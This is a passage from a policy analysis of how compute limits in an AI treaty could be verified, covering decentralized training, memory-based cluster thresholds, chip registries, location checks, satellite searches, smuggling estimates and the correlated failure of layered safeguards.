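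Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs distributed over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Even if both trends continued, catching up would take about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable and that the main difficulty is gathering enough chips. A network with the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could complete a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is below today's frontier but above the EU's threshold.

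*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the strongest sceptical view, that overseers could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that volunteer networks are unlikely to bring this about this decade. But their slow growth is weak evidence about wealthy developers or governments, which could buy the chips they needed.

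### A ceiling that counts memory

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what such a developer could do while staying under MIRI's ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents. He concludes that a cluster ceiling defined by speed alone leaves enough hardware unregistered for a well-funded developer to exceed every existing or proposed run cap.

The precise results are uncertain because the simulator models runs far larger than any demonstrated. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 groups of chips, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many groups. Under more cautious assumptions about one kind of compression, the useful compute in one of his scenarios falls by about half. He also assumes that the developer never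 runs out of new training text, which is doubtful for the largest runs. But Covenant-72B performed better than the simulator had predicted, and methods are still improving. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust, but the figures for runs above 10^26 FLOP much less so. He adds that the extra cost makes this kind of training unattractive today, though stricter regulation could change that.

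His main change to the ceiling is a second threshold, for memory. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it fell below the speed threshold. With less memory at each site, a developer has to waste computation, either by training a smaller model than the compute budget justifies or by dividing the model among sites that communicate slowly.

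Rahman estimates that a violator would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of equal quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50 per cent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published a month before his paper, announced that the draft treaty would include the threshold. It estimated that the cost would nearly double and said the change "closes the distributed training loophole". Rahman is more careful, saying that the threshold makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible.

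A 50 per cent increase in cost would hardly stop a government. The larger number of sites probably matters more, because each one needs equipment, staff and maintenance. Suppose the authorities have a 1 per cent chance of finding any given site in a year, independently of the others. Their chance of finding at least one would be 18 per cent if there were 20 sites and 63 per cent if there were 100.

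Rahman expects the memory threshold to place only a small burden on legitimate users, since research workstations and single servers with eight H100s stay well below it. But newer chips often have more memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a lab could keep only nine H200s without registering them, compared with 16 under the speed threshold alone.

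### Registries, informants and inspections

Rahman rates how well six countermeasures would work against states and against companies and other non-state groups. The ratings are his own judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against non-states | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
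| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Traffic monitoring is rated low because traffic can be encrypted and modern methods exchange little data. The rating also raises doubts about the data-exchange test in Seferis and Fist's method. A cloud company can see more of a customer's activity than an internet provider can, but the overseer would have to set the exchange limit much lower than a 500-fold reduction suggests, and would get more false alarms.

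A chip registry works especially well against divided training because dividing a run wastes computation, so the violator needs more chips than an ordinary data centre would. If authorities can account for most of the world's chips, few are left for a secret network. However, a violator could combine newer chips with older, unregistered hardware.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and would work with chips already in use. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Rahman would extend the idea to reports of unauthorised training. A network with hundreds of sites needs many technicians, and any of them might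 report it. The rating drops to low against states because one country's programme can't easily reach or protect people working on a secret project in another.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to sites that inspectors suspect. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out from 2011, at up to 18 a year. A visit to one small site could produce evidence about others in the same network, but its owner could claim that the site worked alone. With some newer methods, training continues when individual sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting a network's suspected sites at the same time. The authorities would first need a list of those sites, which purchase records and ordinary intelligence work are more likely to provide than measurements of the chips.

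## How reliably can the hardware ceiling be checked?

Two of the measures that Rahman recommends against divided training, a chip registry and short-notice inspections, work only if the authorities know roughly how many AI chips exist and where they are. A hardware ceiling depends on the same knowledge. The basic method is a balance:

chips produced = chips in declared facilities + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed + chips missing

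Manufacturers' records give the total number of chips, owners declare how many they hold, and inspectors count them. If the count falls short of the total, the missing chips may be in a secret data centre, or someone may have miscounted.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating for diverting chips to China, shows how comparing import records with site visits can reveal a gap that neither would reveal alone. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's staff catalogued only about 86,000 when they checked its sites. That leaves about 50,000, more than a third, unexplained. Some may be chips that Nvidia never saw. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the US Senate in December 2026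 that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and distributed training lets many small sites work as one large one. Almost all AI chips, by contrast, pass through a few factories. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale. They describe a system in which authorities follow each new chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored facility. The authorities would refuse most transfers outside the system and halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

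Nobody yet tracks chips from factory to destination across the whole industry. In the past, a company that wanted to be sure where its chips went had employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this method expensive and open to abuse. It would also be hard to repeat for millions of chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that the company follows export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

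Tracking chips at TSMC would also miss the chips China makes for itself. For now these are a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could grow, so a treaty would still need China to open its factories to inspectors.

### What the ownership data can show

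For chips already sold, the best public substitute for a registry is the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. The article also estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating by then, because installation takes three to six months. A stock ceiling would therefore have to cover several million H100-equivalents in warehouses, on lorries and in unfinished buildings.

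Of the 4.5 million not traced to a company, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

That remainder is about as large as the errors in the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the group found it had overstated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents because it hadn't subtracted Oracle's chips properly. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimates come from sales revenue, company spending and analysts' reports. The ranges are wide even for well-documented owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the chips that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI built the data for research, and a government with the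 power to demand serial numbers could do much better. Until one does, a balance based on these figures can't reveal a hidden stock of several hundred thousand.

Much less is known about where the hardware is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

### Inspections and signal delay

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres immediately, and could leave cameras to check that the chips stay there. The count will be accurate only if inspectors can correctly identify the chips. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over servers worth $2.5 billion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the authorities accuse them of using false documents and dummy equipment to deceive auditors. Requiring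 a signed attestation from each chip would be a stronger test than visual inspection.

The same signature can help to locate a chip from a distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers methods based on signal delay the most promising. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

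The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and needs only a software update. Nvidia has built an optional version that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Chinascope says it is about as accurate as ordinary internet location services.

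Either would usually be precise enough to check a national ceiling, but not to distinguish places as close as Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, which are much less than 80 kilometres apart. The method is too imprecise for a cluster ceiling, because a circle with a radius of 80 kilometres covers about 20,000 square kilometres and could contain every data centre in a large city.

Measuring signal delay also can't detect unregistered chips or chips kept offline. For data centres with no internet connection, the Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits. A registry makes the method more useful, because inspectors can visit the last known location of any listed chip that stops replying. A stolen private key would still let another device answer in the chip's place.

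### Searching for undeclared sites

Authorities can spot large data centres from above by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) by combining satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on Huawei's chips. However, nobody was trying to hide that site, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade at smaller sites.

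| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

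The claim that satellite detection works down to about 10 MW rests on one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are weak evidence of a limit, because even a method that found half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The classifier might also begin to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range in which the sample had no sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A search of a whole country would also depend on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres, a figure they don't give.

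The threshold is a level of power, so the number of chips it corresponds to varies. At Horinger's ratio of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a 10 MW site with Huawei chips would have fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, the same 10 MW will support more computing power, so the largest cluster that satellites might miss will grow.

Electricity records are a second way to search for data centres, which use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The method also depends on electricity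 companies cooperating, and their records don't include power that a site generates for itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding it. They think a facility with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they stress that nobody has studied concealment much. Informants, sales records and building permits may reveal sites that satellites miss, though a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

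### How many chips have smugglers moved?

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test of whether authorities can keep track of AI chips. Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The admission confirms that smuggling happens but not how much.

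Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines two calculations:

- The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went astray. Epoch AI adjusts this for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed, and gets about 530,000.
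- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, and gets about 700,000.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Earlier estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. They add little independent support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. The estimates rest partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the figures patchy and probably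 unreliable.

Customs statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may have innocent causes, and the figures cover only one route, but they make a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

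Searching for individual shipments reveals far less than comparing totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade records from 2023 to 2025. That is around 0.4 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures, though C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). Comparing totals seems to be a better way to measure smuggling, though inspecting cargo can stop particular shipments.

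The chips are often shipped in small lots. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, although Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher who has seen shipments range from a handful to 10,000. An installation of 300 chips is far too small for satellites to detect.

This record may be a poor guide to how well outsiders could check a treaty that China had signed. Selling restricted American chips is legal within China, so dealers can advertise them openly. If China enforced a ceiling, fewer dealers would risk selling illegal chips, but outsiders would find it harder to count those who did. If the government wanted to hide chips, it could also control the customs statistics.

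### Old chips and new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, because the hidden site can be smaller and more buildings resemble it. The other two tasks can work at any threshold. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, and can switch them off if monitoring fails. Tracking new chips works as long as only a few factories can make them.

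The reasoning is convincing, but it compares a search that people have tried with a tracking system that nobody has built. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles. Existing export controls do not follow each chip to its final site, so recent smuggling doesn't show that tracking from the factory would fail, though it does show how much money a smuggler could make by defeating such tracking.

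Once tracking works, authorities need to search only for chips sold before it began. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up 38 per cent of it after one year of tracking and 15 per cent after two. But a treaty that froze production would keep that share from falling. At recent growth rates, each year of delay in introducing tracking also more than doubles the number of chips that authorities would later have to trace.

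### Which ceilings can inspectors check today?

A ceiling on a large cloud company is the easiest to check. The company's chips are mostly in big, visible buildings, it publishes accounts, and inspectors could compare its records with those of its suppliers. Inspectors with access to the sites could count the chips much more accurately than Epoch AI can from outside.

Whether authorities can find an undeclared site depends on its size and on whether the owner is hiding it. They have a good chance of finding one above 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if it is concealed. Between 10,000 and 100,000, they could probably find one that nobody had tried to hide. Below 10,000, they would depend mainly on records and informants, and nobody has shown that these work consistently. MIRI's ceiling of 16 chips is hundreds of times below the size that a search from outside could probably detect.

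Even a coarse check of the ceiling is hard when a country is secretive. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents traced to China gives 1.4 to 2.7 million at the end of 2025. If a treaty had set China's ceiling at 2 million, outsiders could not have told whether China was complying. Federal Reserve (2026) figures on China's AI clusters are lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk could only hope that the American government secretly had a credible estimate.

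Declarations and inspections would narrow that range, but owners are least likely to declare smuggled chips. A national ceiling can therefore be verified today only with a margin of error of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, perhaps more than a million. That margin is tolerable if the purpose is to stop a country from doubling a stock of ten million, but it is far too wide to rule out a secret cluster of 80,000, which could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

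## Do the two layers fail for different reasons?

Inspectors can check a hardware ceiling only within a wide margin of error, and every method of checking training runs has gaps. Two imperfect safeguards can still work well together if they rarely miss the same violation.

Suppose a hardware check and a run check each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their failures are independent, 4 per cent of violations get past both (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose 30 per cent of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both checks. That shared cause lets 6 per cent of violations past both (0.3 × 0.2). Each check misses another 14 per cent for unrelated reasons, and these misses overlap by chance on about 2 per cent of violations (0.14 × 0.14). In total, about 8 per cent of violations get past both checks, twice as many as when the failures are independent.

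Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event or weakness defeats two safeguards at the same time. Such failures matter more as the safeguards improve. Suppose each check missed 1 per cent of violations. If their failures were unrelated, 0.01 per cent of violations would get past both. If 30 per cent of the failures had a shared cause, about 0.3 per cent would, which is thirty times as many.

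### Run checks that cover only declared chips

These calculations assume that each check examines every violation, and many layered designs don't work that way. Inspectors who approve and re-run training in monitored facilities never see a run on chips that nobody has declared. Under such a design the misses add up:

missed violations = h + (1 − h) × m

Here h is the chance that a violation uses undeclared chips, and m is the chance that misuse of declared chips goes unnoticed. The formula assumes that nobody finds the undeclared chips.

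| Situation | h | m | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Much better run checks | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Perfect run checks | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Half as many violations on undeclared chips | 10% | 20% | 28% |

The same 20 per cent figures that gave 4 per cent before now give a total of 36 per cent. Better run checks cannot bring the total below h, but searching for hidden sites can. If authorities found half of those sites, the total would fall from 36 to 26 per cent.

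The value of h also depends on the violator's choices. As checks in declared facilities improve, more violators will turn to hidden chips, so h will rise as m falls. Baker and colleagues add that someone could combine a small violation on hidden chips with a small one on declared chips. They suggest a buffer, such as setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation the rule is meant to catch.

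Designers have nonetheless worked mostly on m. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. They write that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

The cap on training runs depends on the hardware ceiling more than the reverse. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors can verify a cap on chip ownership just by checking declarations and looking for undeclared clusters. To verify that nobody has trained a prohibited model, they must also check what the declared chips did.

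Mistakes in the hardware layer can also cause checks on training runs to fail. Compute accounting, for example, works only if inspectors know how many chips a data centre has. Suppose a site registers 100,000 H100s but has 110,000. The declared work can account for all the computing that inspectors expect, while the extra 10,000 chips complete an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months at 40 per cent of peak speed.

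*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar mistake in software that processed a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate checks used the same constants, so they could never disagree about what a status code meant. The errors came to light only on a second pass over the data, prompted by a feeling that the results were thin. The solution was to go back to the catalogue's own definitions. For AI chips, the equivalent is to count the hardware in the building and compare the count with factory records, since two databases that draw on the same registry will agree even when the registry is wrong.

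### Limits that travel with the chip

Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof chips with built-in limits that would block prohibited work even in a secret data centre. Suppose a violator with hidden chips had a 30 per cent chance of defeating the limit. Successful violations on undeclared chips would then fall from 20 to 6 per cent. With the 16 per cent from declared facilities, the total would be 22 per cent instead of 36.

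That estimate assumes every hidden chip has the limit. If half were older chips without it, the total would be 29 per cent. The real figure could be worse, because a violator would prefer old chips. Baker and colleagues consider built-in limits only partly redundant with other ways of dealing with hidden clusters, since authorities would first have to track down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters.

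They also describe a version that would inform other countries without letting them switch anything off. A country would set aside some of its own chips to approve licence requests from its other chips, and foreign inspectors would monitor all communication with the approving chips. The owner of a secret cluster would have to request licences, which the inspectors would learn about. This avoids much of the sovereignty problem with foreign licences, but inspectors could only detect violations, not prevent them.

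The guarantee processors that could add up the computation in a shared run exist only as designs, so this second chance to stop a diverted chip is still hypothetical.

### Causes of failure

The table compares the main enforcement methods. "Fails" means the cause can largely defeat a method, and "weaker" means the method still helps. These ratings are judgements based on how each method works, since nobody has measured them in practice.

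| Cause | Chip registry and inspections | Limits in the chip | External link limits | Run approval and re-running | Cloud companies' records | When both layers share the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared stock | Fails | Weaker | Fails | Fails | Fails | Always, unless the chips carry the run limit |
| Stolen keys | Weaker | Fails | Holds | Weaker | Holds | When both rely on the chip's signature |
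| False declarations | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | When run checks use the declared number of chips |
| Captured inspectors | Fails | Weaker | Fails | Fails | Weaker | When one body checks both |
| Better algorithms | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Always |
| Low-communication training | Weaker | Holds | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | When the hardware limit applies to clusters, not total stock |
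| Withdrawal by a state | Fails | Weaker | Fails | Fails | Fails | Always |

Designers can remove some of these shared causes. They can use different keys for locating chips and for licensing them, so that one stolen key doesn't defeat both. They can also have one body count the chips and another review the runs. An inspector bribed or threatened by a government could then hide chips or approve a prohibited run, but not both. The drawback is that reviewers need accurate chip counts and would have to get them from an organisation they don't control.

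Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, which weakens both the hardware ceiling and the run cap. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while societies prepare defences against them. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty support both limits, so if those restrictions fail, both limits become too high at the same time, even if inspections work perfectly.

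A state that withdraws can expel inspectors, reconnect its data centres and order its cloud companies to stop reporting. Expiring licences would delay it, for a time that depends on the licence terms and how quickly its engineers could defeat the locks. The delay might be much shorter for a country that makes its own chips. Foreign intelligence agencies could continue to watch the country, but the rest of the system could no longer stop a violation they reported.

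### What happened when programmers worked separately

Two organisations may not fail independently, even if they have separate staff and equipment. Software engineers assumed independent failures in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. If each program fails rarely and independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

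Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each version passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

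Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that the specification was sound and that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

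They cautioned that the experiment used one small program, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result didn't show that using several versions was useless. A recent repeat supports that last point. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write 48 versions from the same specification. Two or more failed together in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is a useful improvement, but the average would have been below one if the failures had been independent.

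Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided a model that explains such results. Some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. If difficulty is the chance that a typical program fails on a given input, then:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. To apply this to enforcement, suppose that two similar checks each miss 5 per cent of ordinary violations and 35 per cent of well-hidden ones, and that half of all violations are well hidden. Each check misses 20 per cent of violations overall, but 6.25 per cent get past both, rather than the 4 per cent expected if the checks failed independently. The programmers' test cases were random, but a violator can choose how well to hide a violation,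 and one who always hides it well will get past both checks about 12 per cent of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two methods find the same inputs difficult. It can be negative, in which case two safeguards do better together than independent ones would. Suppose one check misses 35 per cent of well-hidden violations and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, while the other does the reverse. Each still misses 20 per cent on average, but both miss the same violation only 1.75 per cent of the time, whichever kind a violator chooses.

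In a layered design, it matters more that the two checks have trouble detecting different violations than that different people run them. Two teams of inspectors who search for the same visible signs of a data centre will probably miss the same buildings, such as one that looks like a warehouse. An informant inside that building could still report it.

Confirming that two checks are independent would be hard. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to measure. A treaty could tolerate a higher rate of misses, so testing is more realistic. Governments could stage mock violations and count how many got past both checks. But out of 100 mock violations, about four would get past both if the checks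 in the opening example were independent, and about eight if they shared 30 per cent of their causes. A result of six would fit either. Real violators might also use methods that the organisers hadn't thought of.

### Six verification layers

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed case for combining several kinds of verification. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose "six largely independent verification approaches". They argue that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself, and that the six together would provide substantial redundancy.

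| Layer | How it would work | What could defeat it along with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved firmware and sign records of their work | Flaws that run through a whole supply chain |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | Encryption, or flaws in the computers that analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure signals such as power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Flaws in the same computers, or a false count of chips |
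| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | The same small and loyal team |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and computer intrusion | Strict secrecy |

The benefit depends heavily on how independent the layers are. Suppose each of the six layers misses half of all violations. If they all failed independently, 1.6 per cent of violations would escape all of them. If the three technical layers always failed together, and the three that rely on people or intelligence did too, but the two groups failed independently of each other, the figure would be 25 per cent. Reality is probably somewhere between these two cases.

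Hidden chips are a problem for the technical layers because taps and sensors can monitor only data centres that inspectors know about. For undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues instead propose tracking each chip from the factory and putting chips in locked, tamper-proof servers. The locked servers resemble the locked chips in the first layer, and authorities would still have to deal with older chips covered by neither measure. The kind of violation that a run check is most likely to miss therefore faces fewer than three separate technical checks.

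The technical layers also share security problems. Each relies on hardware, firmware and software that a hostile state might try to compromise, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the same solutions might work for several layers. Sharing solutions would save money, but a flaw in one could affect every layer that used it. Designs with several components have a similar problem. The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose needs both verification equipment at the developer's site and a jointly verified data centre, but it is only one layer because the data centre can do little if it receives false information from the equipment.

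Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. Chips that encrypt their data protect a developer's secrets and support the first layer, but make the data unreadable to network taps. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys in a limited way, or turning encryption off in normal operation and occasionally testing the chips' security features on a small part of the hardware.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A violation would be hard to keep secret among that many people. But a government could use a much smaller group and watch its members closely, which would make both reports and honest interviews less likely. Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, though data centres would still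 need builders and maintenance staff.

On the other hand, the layers that rely on people can reinforce the technical ones, because defeating a technical safeguard usually takes more people. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, since it requires several approvals. Another expert estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A government that wanted to break the chips' protection might have to recruit from that group, and inspectors could give the leading researchers a safe way to report the attempt. This is close to the negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model, since a plan that defeats the chips' protection is more likely to have a witness.

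The claim that the layers fail independently also applies only to large violations. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A small project can involve few people and fall within the sensors' margin of error, so its size weakens several layers at once. Only the chips' own features and the network taps might still work at that scale. Exceeding a run cap of 10^27 FLOP takes a large project, which several layers could detect, but exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes far fewer chips than these layers are meant to oversee. If an enormous network of consumer devices could train a dangerous model, the on-chip and off-chip layers would both fail, though having so many participants would make it more likely that somebody talked.

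Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be vulnerable until researchers make substantial progress, while the others could begin with relatively little preparation. An agreement that started soon would therefore have far fewer than six working layers.

### Which pairings are most independent?

A chip registry combined with run approval in registered facilities is probably the least independent pairing. Both fail when chips are missing from the registry, and the run checks may use the registry's chip counts. Adding limits on external links helps against misuse of registered chips, but not unregistered ones.

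In theory, the best combination is a physical count of chips and a cap on training runs that is built into the chips. Inspectors would compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number they counted in data centres. A forged digital signature couldn't hide a missing chip from that count, and the chip would still have the cap built in. A violator using new chips would therefore have to divert them and also defeat the protection on each one, and these tasks take different skills and usually different people.

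The two layers would still share some weaknesses, mostly involving the manufacturer, which supplies the production figures for the count and signs the firmware that contains the limit. Inspectors at the factories and packaging plants would provide a separate production count, and requiring several parties to sign the firmware would make it harder for one company to remove the limit. Remote location checks are less useful as a second safeguard because they rely on the chip's private key, and a stolen key could undermine both the location check and the chip's records of its work.

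Until chips with such limits exist, the most independent evidence about known data centres may come from combining physical inspections with cloud companies' billing records. If customers have paid for more chip time than the registered chips could supply, either the bills or the registry must be wrong. Neither source covers a secret government site that rents nothing, so an independent check there would have to come from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They could also report misuse of declared chips, so they are the only sources available today that cover both problems without relying on the chip registry.

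## Does a second layer reduce evasion or mostly add complexity?

Even when two limits fail for different reasons, the second one uses up money, staff and political goodwill. It can also make people more careless about the first.

### What two limits can do that one can't

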